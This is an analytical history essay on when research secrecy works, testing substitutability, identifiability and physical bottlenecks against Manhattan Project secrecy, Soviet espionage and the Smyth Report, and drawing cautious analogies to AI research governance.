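# When research can be kept secret: substitutes, recognisable content and physical bottlenecks, from nuclear weapons to AI

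## Three conditions for keeping research secret

Research secrecy is the practice of withholding scientific or technical results from rivals, or from anyone who might use them to do harm. Companies protect trade secrets, and governments classify information, legally restricting who may see it. The best-known case is the atomic bomb, which the United States developed in secret during the Second World War through the Manhattan Project. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a legal category, Restricted Data, for information on nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. Under the "born secret" doctrine, this information is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. People who expect severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether governments could keep some AI research secret in a similar way.

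*Restricting Dangerous Research*, a paper produced through a summer research fellowship and posted on the discussion site LessWrong in 2025, is mostly discouraging about whether research can be kept secret. It reviews past restrictions on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research and recommends an international treaty. It also names three conditions that made nuclear secrecy feasible in the early Cold War and argues that each is weaker for AI.

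Secret knowledge about nuclear weapons had few substitutes. A schematic of the implosion method (squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives until it detonates), or of the Teller-Ulam design for the hydrogen bomb, spared its owner a long series of experiments. The sensitive parts were also easy to recognise. A censor could look for data on separating isotopes (variants of an element that differ in weight) or for the exact critical mass of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. And nobody could use the knowledge without enriched material, and foreign governments could detect the mines, reactors and shipments of special equipment involved in producing it.

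According to the paper, AI researchers move between competing companies and probably take what they know with them, despite nondisclosure agreements. The paper also argues that whether an AI system is benign or harmful often depends on context, so no clear red flag marks the harmful one. And to train a dangerous model, a company needs only a commercial cloud provider or a cluster of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), rather than an enrichment plant.

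The conditions are plausible, and older writing on classification contains versions of them. But the two paragraphs that present them leave them loosely defined, and one of the AI examples illustrates something else.

### Substitutes, rediscovery and leaks

Substitutability is how easily someone without the secret can get the same result another way, and secrecy works better when substitutability is low. An outsider may rediscover the secret, find a different method that does the same job, or work the secret out from a product.

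The chance that others will discover a scientific fact independently never falls to zero. The physicist L. N. Ridenour told a Senate committee in February 1946 that nobody could find out a number he had thought of and kept to himself, but that others could find the critical mass of uranium-235 without his help. Quist (1993) made this a general distinction in *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook from the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee. The chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets* treats the date of an invasion as a subjective secret, because a government chose it and an enemy can learn it only through spies or indiscretion. A fact of nature is an objective secret, which competent scientists elsewhere can also find. Engineering methods are also objective secrets, and are if anything harder to monopolise, since several methods can usually exploit the same fact.

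Nearly everything worth hiding about the bomb was of the objective kind. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told Congress in 1945 that other nations could solve its hundreds of technical problems, such as the purification of metals, if they put in the money, labour and time. He called it "merely a case of relative speed". Low substitutability in this field therefore means that rediscovery is slow and expensive. Secrecy succeeds if it delays a rival, since it cannot prevent rediscovery permanently.

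Another of Quist's chapters, *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, gives classifiers practical tests. The case for classifying information is weaker if anybody has published it, at home or abroad, if a foreign scientist could get it by a simple calculation or a minor experiment, if someone could learn it by taking apart a product on the market, or if others are about to make the same discovery. Quist adds that some innovations become close to inevitable as knowledge builds up and a national need draws attention to the same problem.

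A leak differs from independent rediscovery in that the secret itself reaches an outsider, through a spy, a theft, a careless publication or a departing employee. *Restricting Dangerous Research* bases its claim of high substitutability in AI on staff changing employers, which is a form of leak. This suggests that AI companies keep their secrets badly, which may well be true, but it does not show that a rival could have made the same discoveries alone. Similarly, the Soviet Union's success in spying on the Manhattan Project does not prove that the bomb was easy to rediscover. An organisation can guard against leaks by vetting its staff, securing its computers and dividing up the work so that few people know all of it, but these measures do not slow down a competent outsider who starts from public knowledge.

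An outsider getting the result without inside help would be better evidence of substitutability. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a small case. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can copy them as a file.) Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to demonstrate that a malicious actor could easily do the same. However, they could use the good deal of information that OpenAI had already published about the model. The case is therefore evidence that withholding a product protects little once the method is public, but it is weaker evidence about methods that a company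 keeps secret.

Leaks also vary in how much they help a rival. A stolen report is less useful than it may seem, and an engineer who changes employers is more useful, because some of the skill involved is tacit, meaning that people gain it by practice and by working beside others, and documents do not fully convey it. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues from the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections that such skill is crucial to weapons development. It argues that if a generation of designers left no successors, a country that started again would partly have to reinvent the bomb. An American panel on Soviet access to university research took a similar view of technical know-how in general. It wrote in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982) that know-how rarely passes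 in writing or in brief conversations and takes long hands-on acquaintance to acquire.

### What a reviewer can recognise

Identifiability is how reliably a reviewer can tell sensitive content from harmless content before publication. Content can be easy to identify and still be substitutable. *Restricting Dangerous Research* gives the critical mass of uranium-235 as an example of a number that a censor would spot at once, and Ridenour gave the same number as an example of something that foreign scientists could find out unaided. Both are right, and because foreign scientists could eventually rediscover the figure, even a perfect censor would only have delayed them.

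When the paper turns to AI, its focus shifts slightly to telling harmful *systems* from benign ones, whereas a reviewer of research must judge what others could do with a manuscript. The problems are related, since nobody can list sensitive results without some idea of which ones lead to dangerous systems. But a reviewer might easily recognise a particular training method in a manuscript and still not know whether its eventual use will be harmful.

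Reviewers also have to catch almost every paper that would reveal the secret. Suppose researchers submit 50 papers, any one of which would give the secret away, and reviewers catch each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that none gets out is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. Reviewers would have to catch 98.6% of such papers for a 50% chance of keeping the secret, and 99.8% for a 90% chance. If a reader needed any three of the papers to work out the secret, reviewers who catch 95% would keep it about 54% of the time. These figures depend on the assumption of independence, because reviewers who all misunderstand a topic in the same way may miss all 50 papers, while reviewers who understand it may stop every one.

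A strict reviewer also stops many harmless papers. Suppose the 50 dangerous papers arrive among 10,000, and the reviewers wrongly stop 5% of the harmless ones. They then hold up nearly 500 harmless papers to catch 47 or 48 dangerous ones. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advised the American defence department, thought that officials had in practice classified far too much. According to an excerpt in *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*, from the Federation of American Scientists, it thought the department could profitably cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps as much as 90 percent.

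Review before publication also covers only one of the ways research can leak. The National Academies panel examined cases in which the United States had lost technology critical to its security, and found no documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. It was confident that the country had lost more through other means, including legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trade and transfers through third parties.

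### Physical bottlenecks and the length of the delay

A physical bottleneck is a scarce, costly or visible material or facility that people must have to use the knowledge. Scarcity and cost limit who can use it, and visibility warns other countries that someone is trying to. For nuclear weapons, the main bottleneck is fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium able to sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists it first among the things a country needs, before the physicists, processing plants, money and test site. The closest equivalent in AI is compute, the computing work or hardware used to train, test or run models. Computing work is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

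Model weights complicate the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Training a model may take a great deal of compute, but the resulting weights fit in a file, and anyone who copies the file can skip the training. Shevlane and Dafoe note that published weights are especially useful to people who could not pay for the training themselves. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough hardware to run the model, whereas someone who steals enriched uranium must still build a bomb.

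How much a bottleneck adds to secrecy depends on the order in which a rival does things. Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, treat a country's first small batch of weapons as an industrial project, from uranium ore to final assembly, and estimate the earliest it could finish, given how the tasks interact. A much cruder model, original to this report and with invented numbers, is enough here. Suppose a rival needs k years to get the knowledge and p years to build the plant. If the rival can't start construction until it has the knowledge, it needs k + p years. If it can do both at once, it needs whichever is longer, max(k, p). In this example, secrecy raises k from 1 year to 4.

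| Situation | Total with k = 1 | Total with k = 4 | Delay from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant takes 5 years, construction waits for the knowledge | 6 years | 9 years | 3 years |
| Plant takes 5 years, both proceed together | 5 years | 5 years | none |
| Rival steals the material and needs no plant | 1 year | 4 years | 3 years |

When the research and the construction of the plant proceed together, secrecy delays the bomb only if it pushes k beyond five years. The plant takes five years in any case, and the scientists have their answer a year before it opens. A strong physical bottleneck can thus make secrecy unnecessary, which is easy to miss when it appears on a list of things that make secrecy feasible. Harney and colleagues also estimate the timetable of a country that acquires stolen enriched uranium metal and skips some of the steps. In the simple model, such a country waits only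 for the knowledge, so secrecy that lengthens k does delay its bomb.

Real projects mix these arrangements. A country has to know how to enrich uranium before it can build an enrichment plant, so each year that secrecy delays this knowledge tends to delay the project by a year. Bomb design takes far less money than a plant, and a country can work on it while building the plant, so secrecy about design may not delay the project at all. The bottleneck can also strengthen secrecy, because some knowledge comes only from experiments on the scarce material. *Subjective and Objective Secrets* gives the example of the number of neutrons that a uranium-235 nucleus releases when it splits, which competent scientists can measure if they have the proper materials and equipment. Lacking these raises a country's k as well as its p.

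The value of a delay depends on how fast the field moves. The National Academies panel, which saw the basic justification for controls as slowing the growth of Soviet military power, would have restricted university research only where a technology met all four of its tests. The United States, or allies with equally secure controls, had to be the only source. The technology had to have identifiable direct military applications or involve production techniques with both civilian and military uses. It had to be developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to application. And its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term advantage. The first two tests closely resemble low substitutability and identifiability, four decades before the LessWrong paper. The panel had no test for physical bottlenecks, but its last two tests dealt directly with time.

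### Whether secrecy is worth having

The three conditions concern only whether secrecy can work. All three could hold for a vaccine recipe, and hiding it would still be a bad idea. Shevlane and Dafoe offer the clearest treatment of whether secrecy is desirable, asking when publishing research helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could apply it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on the kind of material. A scientific insight matters most to strong groups that could almost have discovered it themselves, and working code to weaker ones that could not have written it. Researchers often argue that their paper does no harm because another group will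 soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and reply that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This bears on substitutability too, because a rule that binds every laboratory could achieve a lot even where one laboratory's silence may achieve very little.

On the defenders' side, everything turns on whether a good defence exists and how cheaply it spreads. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to millions of machines automatically, so disclosing the flaw, after a warning to the maker, usually favours defence. Research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s was at the other extreme. Publishing it would have raised the ability of India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, and the blueprint of a centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, does not help anyone design a better bunker.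 (In a footnote they allow that the spread of nuclear weapons can also deter attack.)

They consider publishing AI research more dangerous than publishing software flaws, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people are not going to stop trusting familiar voices. They tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will aid misuse more than protection. They wrote in the GPT-2 era and considered only security, not what open research contributes to science, prosperity and public oversight.

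Those omitted benefits can be large, and some of them are military. Ridenour held in 1945 that a country keeps its scientific lead through "security by achievement", which means letting its own scientists talk freely. The National Academies panel reached much the same view. It gave the example of transistor research, whose free circulation in the early 1950s, it said, stimulated the American electronics and computer industries and led to their superiority. Secrecy leaves its owner worse off against a rival if it slows the owner's research more than the rival's. This argument applies only if the owner wants the technology to advance. Someone who wants to hold back a dangerous line of AI research may count slower progress at home as a gain.

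### The nuclear comparison and its critics

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and collects reasonable objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is digital and hard to detect. Private companies do much of the work that states once did. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons. AI also develops quickly and unpredictably.

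Hatz accepts the differences but thinks the comparison is still useful. She argues that nuclear history provides a vocabulary for strategic problems and makes radical proposals thinkable, since statesmen once seriously discussed putting atomic energy under international control. It also provides warnings, because learning why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Her best example is compute. Applying the logic of controlling fissile material to advanced chips, as several of the works do, shows where it fails: chips emit no radiation for an inspector to detect, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

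Her sample somewhat favours the analogy. She included only works that set out to draw insights from the nuclear case, and excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with nuclear history or theory, so the remaining authors were likely to find uses for it. The reply is still logically sound, but it requires an accurate account of the nuclear case, and the works she reviews disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace, who studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research quiet before the bomb existed, found limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying that even security on the level of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, would leave rival AI teams close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe worried more that secrecy harms deliberation within an organisation and undermines the trust that countries need to cooperate.

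## The atomic bomb, 1939–1949

Nuclear physicists began keeping secrets before any government asked them to. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd, then living in England, thought of the neutron chain reaction. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two or more, those could hit other nuclei, and the reaction would multiply. He did not know which element would react this way, but he filed a patent, asked the British authorities to keep it secret and assigned it to the Navy. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, and published almost at once. Szilárd saw that fission might be the reaction he had been looking for.

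According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Lev Landau in the Soviet Union was the only physicist besides Leo Szilard who had thought of the neutron chain reaction before fission was discovered. Once news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week.

### The physicists' own censorship

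Szilárd cabled physicists in several countries and asked them not to publish on chain reactions. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says in Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that American, British and Danish scientists agreed, but Joliot, in Paris, did not.

Joliot's team published papers in *Nature* in March and April 1939. The second paper reported that each fission released 3.5 neutrons on average. The modern figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. A week after the second paper, the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions, and on the same day German officials held a secret meeting on fission. The meeting led directly to a secret project in the war office.

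Voluntary secrecy fails if one person who has the result refuses to join, and here several people had it. Fermi also wanted to publish, though he gave way, and Ord remarks that he and Joliot had an obvious conflict of interest, since the discoveries were their own. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected on principle, because he thought science had to be completely open and stand above national disputes. But Joliot's silence probably would not have delayed Germany much. Substitutability was about as high as it could be, since a competent German laboratory could have measured the neutrons for itself.

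Wellerstein credits the campaign with "a modest amount of success" and thinks its main effect came later. The campaign got physicists used to thinking about weapons and created their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds. Individuals censored themselves at first, then the physics journals screened papers, then civilian officials took over, and by 1943 the army was running a full system of military secrecy. Almost everyone involved thought this would be temporary, and even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end shortly after the war.

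Katja Grace conducted the interview for her case study of Szilárd. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, announced the study in *New report* (2015). According to the announcement, the study was meant to check whether Szilárd really had foreseen a disruptive technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk. Grace found little clear success, but according to Hatz, Grace thought the secrecy efforts had probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might apply their research. This agrees closely with Wellerstein's view, unsurprisingly, since he was one of her sources.

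### Graphite and plutonium

In 1940 and 1941 American physicists withheld two results that mattered more. The first was Fermi's measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them, and the two main candidates were graphite and heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen). Fermi found graphite suitable, and Szilárd persuaded him not to publish.

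In Germany, Walther Bothe made the same kind of measurement and got a discouraging result, perhaps because his sample contained impurities, as Ord suggests. The German project dropped graphite and relied on heavy water instead. The world's main heavy water plant was in German-occupied Norway, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged it and destroyed its stocks. It is still unclear whether enough heavy water reached Germany for a plutonium programme.

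This looks like the best case for the physicists' censorship, because a published American figure might have prompted the Germans to repeat the experiment. British physicists had made the same mistake and learned of it from the Americans. However, Soviet physicists also measured graphite correctly and published their result in 1940 in the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal. As far as Ord can tell, none of the countries that would have benefited noticed. A paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, would probably have attracted more readers, but the Germans were missing a fact already in print. They also kept using an inefficient reactor layout until February 1945. Withholding Fermi's figure may have slowed them, but it is an exaggeration to say it stopped a German bomb.

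The second result concerned plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. Szilárd persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back an article suggesting that plutonium could be used in a bomb. Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California, which first produced plutonium, sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review* and agreed to delay their publication. The journal printed one of them in 1946 with a note, quoted by Bernstein in *Secrets*, that the authors had "voluntarily withheld" the letter until the end of the war and that parts of the text had been omitted to meet the declassification standards of the time.

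| Result | Who else reached it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| A chain reaction in uranium | Several physicists, within about a week | Joliot's team published in 1939 |
| Graphite as a moderator | Soviet physicists got it right, British and German physicists got it wrong | Soviet physicists published in 1940, Fermi withheld his figure |
| Plutonium as bomb material | German physicists in July 1940, British physicists by early 1941 | American physicists withheld it, Soviet spies passed it on in 1943 |

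German and British physicists worked out the value of plutonium within a year of the Americans, without Seaborg's letters. Soviet physicists did not, although another Californian group had published a strong clue in 1940, its discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Several scientists working on fission protested the publication because they saw the connection. Soviet physicists found the article about three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium.

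So a rival may fail to rediscover something that is fairly easy to find, and may even overlook it in a journal. This makes substitutability hard to judge in advance. A reviewer considering the question in 1940 would have had to conclude that competent foreigners could learn about graphite or plutonium without American help, which was true of only some countries.

### What the silence gave away

American physicists also gave information away by ceasing to publish. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that prominent American names had disappeared from the journals and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. Ord dates this Soviet realisation to 1940, but Flerov's well-known letter to Stalin is from April 1942. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, quotes a passage from the letter in which Flerov mocks the sceptics for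 arguing that a bomb would be too good to be true, since "Nature seldom proves favorable to man".

By the time Flerov drew his inference, the Soviet government had better evidence. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had given the Soviets a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was practicable. By early 1942 several spies had reported that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on one. Stalin's intelligence service therefore learned little from the silence, though an outsider like Flerov could learn a great deal from it. Ord doubts that the Americans had any realistic way of avoiding this side effect.

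The sceptics whom Flerov mocked had reason for doubt, because nobody knew whether a bomb would take years or decades, or how much it would cost. Ord compares governments' choice to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers, because a government might spend heavily and get no weapon. This uncertainty held the United States back too. It spent about $15 million in the three years to September 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

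Knowing that a bomb was feasible was therefore very valuable, although this was only the answer to a yes-or-no question. The only sure way to find out independently was to build one. But the United States could not use the bomb without revealing that it was feasible. The Soviet programme expanded in 1942 and again immediately after Hiroshima.

### Compartments

The American army took charge of the bomb project in 1942 and brought its own security methods. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), drawing on Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, describes how the army vetted staff, fenced off sites, censored letters and divided up the work so that people knew only what their jobs required. This last practice, compartmentalisation, was General Groves's favourite. At Los Alamos the colour of a person's badge showed what they were allowed to know.

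Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were helping to make an atomic weapon. That would be about 1,250 of the roughly 125,000 people employed at the project's peak, or about 5,000 of the roughly 500,000 who worked on it at some point.

Compartmentalisation hindered the work, and the scientists resisted it. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Groves that technical progress required them to talk freely across specialities. He got his way, and held a regular colloquium where the leading scientists shared their problems and results. Information was therefore least restricted among the people who knew most. One of the scientists at Los Alamos was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British mission and was spying for the Soviet Union.

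Groves's secrecy policy was still partly successful, though it failed against the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Shapin says that Fuchs seems to have known little about plutonium production, which went on elsewhere, though he passed on a great deal about the bomb itself. German and Japanese spies appear to have achieved little, although the evidence on them is thin.

Groves also hid the project from most of the American government, partly because he and his colleagues feared that politicians would think it a waste of money and stop paying for it. By his own count, seven members of Congress officially knew about the bomb as the work neared success. Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president in April 1945, probably later than Stalin did.

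### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Manhattan Project published a technical history of its work. The Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had written it at Groves's request. It described how the project was organised, the basic physics and the main ways of making bomb materials, but left out the most sensitive parts of weapon design. By the end of 1946 it had sold more than 103,000 copies. Even physicists on the project learned from it what other groups had been doing.

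Groves had practical reasons to publish an official account. Thousands of scientists were about to go home, journalists were asking questions, and some of the story was bound to come out. The report made clear what people could discuss, and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed secrets the report omitted. Groves also had to account for nearly $2 billion, and many officials felt that citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon.

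According to Shapin, officials defended the contents on the grounds that each item was common knowledge among scientists and engineers in the field, would soon come out anyway, or was of no real importance to another country that wanted a bomb. The first two grounds are judgements of substitutability and resemble the tests in Quist's handbook. The third requires identifiability, since a reviewer has to know what a foreign bomb project would find useful.

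Many important people opposed publication, and the dispute was largely about this third ground. Groves thought the valuable secrets were the advanced technical ones. His critics replied that even a general outline of the American programme would save a rival time, because it would show which approaches had worked. The historian Michael Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers they drafted into the project.

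Ord thinks the report was of relatively little use to the Soviet Union, whose spies had already supplied much of its content, and that it mainly confirmed their sometimes unreliable material. The two views can be reconciled. The heads of the Soviet project may have learned little from the report, but because it was published they could give a translation to anyone, whereas they could hardly hand stolen documents to thousands of engineers.

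Smyth's reviewers knew the subject better than any later censor could, but they mistakenly left in a sentence about a problem that can stall a reactor. They removed it from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

A censor would have needed to know the correct critical mass to tell which papers about it were dangerous, even though *Restricting Dangerous Research* gives it as a number any censor would recognise. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot, published an estimate of 44 tons for a bare sphere of uranium-235. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, arrived at a vastly smaller figure and sent it to the British government in a secret memorandum. A censor working by subject could easily have recognised the topic and would have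 stopped both papers, although Perrin's could only have reassured a reader that a bomb was impractical.

The report may also have protected some secrets by drawing attention elsewhere. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews of Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, highlights his argument that the report's emphasis on administrators and basic physics hid the work of chemists, metallurgists and engineers, which included the secrets the government valued most.

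### What the spies passed on

The Soviet Union collected perhaps 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the scientific work, reviewed about 3,000 pages in 1944 alone. In the spring of 1943 one unidentified source supplied 237 summaries of secret American papers. Fuchs, the young physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all passed on information from Los Alamos. Most of the important spies acted from political conviction, and Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than offers of money.

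In 1943, Soviet physicists learned from spies that they had been wrong to think a reactor needed enriched uranium. Once they knew this, they found the right arrangement almost immediately. Spies also told them about plutonium and later gave them a detailed account of a working design, which they copied for their first bomb. Because more than one spy supplied the design, they could be more confident that it was not a trick.

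Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Ord cites Richard Rhodes for the higher figure, which is based mainly on the Soviets learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, 29 months later. The US government published the Smyth Report that August, so the estimate depends on the assumption that without spies the Soviets would have learned about plutonium from the report. If the United States had published nothing, espionage would presumably have saved them more time.

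However, the Soviet Union could not do much with the news in 1943, because it had about 20 scientists on the project and only a couple of tonnes of uranium. For some of the 29 months, the project would therefore have been short of people and material whatever its scientists knew.

Soviet engineers also had much work left to do after receiving stolen documents. Gordin notes that basic materials such as solder and epoxy differed between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the engineers had to establish the properties of their own materials even in the few cases where they had full American details. This fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge, though here the missing skill delayed the Soviet copy but did not prevent it.

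### Uranium and the American monopoly

The dates suggest that material held the Soviet project back more than knowledge did. Fuchs delivered his most detailed description of the bomb in October 1945, but the first Soviet test came almost four years later, in August 1949. The United States had taken less than three years from its full commitment in September 1942 to its first test, working everything out as it went. If the Soviet Union had lacked mainly information, it should have been faster than that, though the comparison is rough because the country was recovering from a devastating war.

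American spending also shows how large the physical bottleneck was. About 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge, where the main plants enriched uranium, and 20% to Hanford, where reactors made plutonium. Only 4% each went to Los Alamos and to other research and development. These shares understate how scarce good physicists were, as Ord says, because scientists cost little to employ and no country could quickly get more of them.

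The Soviet Union was also short of uranium ore. Kurchatov said that uranium captured in Germany at the end of the war brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. If he was right, the captured uranium saved about as much time as the lower estimate for years of spying in two other countries. The two savings can't just be added together because, as in the simple timing model above, a project that is waiting for uranium doesn't finish sooner by learning more physics.

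Groves understood the importance of ore and tried to buy all of it through the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body that acquired supplies around the world. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Groves predicted in September 1944 that the Trust could control 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war. In December 1945 he claimed that it controlled 97% of world uranium output. He expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last a long time, perhaps as long as twenty years. Many scientists thought it might last only five, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb after four.

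Groves was right that uranium was the bottleneck, but his figures were shares of current output, which show only who controls the existing mines. A government that badly wants a bomb will open new mines and accept poor ore at a high price, and there is enough uranium in low-grade ore that nobody could have controlled the supply for long. American officials also believed that the Soviet economy was too weak to mount a challenge, but a dictatorship could find the money. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that Soviet output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

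The other early nuclear powers took longer. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American bomb, so it had legitimate access to much of what the Soviet Union had to steal. Yet it did not test a bomb until 1952. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964. To build a bomb quickly, a country needed the plants and the will to pay for them, as well as knowledge of the bomb.

This matters for Ord's argument from Soviet spying that rival AI teams would stay close behind even a project guarded as well as Los Alamos. He estimates that the project's key ideas would leak in between two months and two years. That would leave almost no time for safety work, so he argues that this work cannot wait until AI is nearly powerful enough to be dangerous. He considers the objection that the Soviet Union was a special case because it had a large spy network and many sympathisers abroad (about 150 people belonged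 to communist cells at Cambridge University alone), and because, as an ally, it openly received American industrial information and even a little uranium. He guesses that spying will remain effective anyway, and that a belief in open technology might motivate future leakers as communism did then.

There is strong evidence that ideas leak, but weaker support for inferring that a rival who gets them will be close behind. The Soviet Union had the central ideas for the bomb early and was still four years behind the United States. Ord's conclusion would follow if rivals in AI mainly lacked ideas, but it would be less secure if they also lacked something as hard to get as bomb material was in 1945.

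### Secrecy and international control

Some American officials thought that secrecy about the science was misplaced. Vannevar Bush, who had led wartime research, wrote to Truman in September 1945 that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in construction details and manufacturing processes. He argued that the government could not hide the underlying science from the Soviet Union without also hiding it from most American scientists. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American proposal of 1946, proposed that an international body control uranium and the dangerous atomic plants, after which scientific secrecy would become unnecessary.

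The United States put a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, secrecy had already damaged the American debate. Groves could win arguments by telling opponents that they did not know what he knew. The public gave special weight to his forecast of a long monopoly because they assumed it rested on secret information, and he persuaded Truman of it directly. Bush, the chemist James Conant and Szilárd believed the Soviet Union could get high-grade ore and build a bomb fairly soon, but the project's compartmentalisation prevented them from making their case in late 1944 and early 1945.

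Groves did know about the ore purchases, which he treated as a state secret. A Soviet spy, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, reported the purchasing scheme to Moscow in February 1945. The secrecy therefore hid the basis of the forecast from Americans who might have questioned it, but not from the Soviet government, whose work the forecast was about.

Secrecy also hampered military planners. A plan of January 1946 listed 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. The United States had about seven at the end of that year. The officers who wrote the plan did not have access to the real number, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff formally complained that Groves was denying them intelligence.

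These examples are convincing evidence of bad deliberation, but it is harder to show that secrecy prevented an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that Bernard Baruch and his team did not try harder to reach a deal because they expected the United States to remain dominant for decades without one, a belief that Groves's forecast encouraged. The revelation of Soviet spying in February 1946 also turned many Americans against international control. But Rindzevičiūtė, introducing the roundtable, thinks it very unlikely that the Soviet Union would have supported such controls in the 1940s, given Stalin's paranoia and his government's distrust of the West. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps diplomacy, because it lets leaders make offers that a hostile public would punish.

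In 1946 Congress chose to protect information and created the category of Restricted Data, and the arrest of Fuchs in 1950 seemed to prove that choice right. Shapin describes how officials concluded that secret knowledge was the key, rather than know-how, industry or material, and decided to guard it more strictly. They tightened political vetting and compartmentalization just as the weapons laboratories were starting work on the hydrogen bomb and needed every good scientist they could recruit.

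## The Nth Country Experiment, 1964–1967

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which had been designing nuclear weapons since the early 1950s, tested how much protection the secrecy of bomb design provided. It asked a few young physicists to design an atomic bomb without seeing any classified information. If they succeeded, a foreign government could presumably do the same, and the secrecy that officials had tightened after Fuchs's arrest would provide only limited protection.

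In the 1950s, intelligence analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France got it in 1960, they began to worry about an unspecified "Nth" country, which gave the experiment its name. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025).

### Three physicists and a committee

David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden received their doctorates in 1964, for research on beta decay, solid-state physics and liquid helium. Dobson and Pipkorn began the project in May 1964 and worked on it half time. Selden joined full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember having heard of implosion. When Livermore interviewed Selden, he tried to recall everything he knew about nuclear physics and found it strange that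 his interviewer did not mind how little he knew. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) slightly exaggerates in saying the three had no nuclear knowledge, since Selden had taken a one-semester course from a professor who had worked at Los Alamos.

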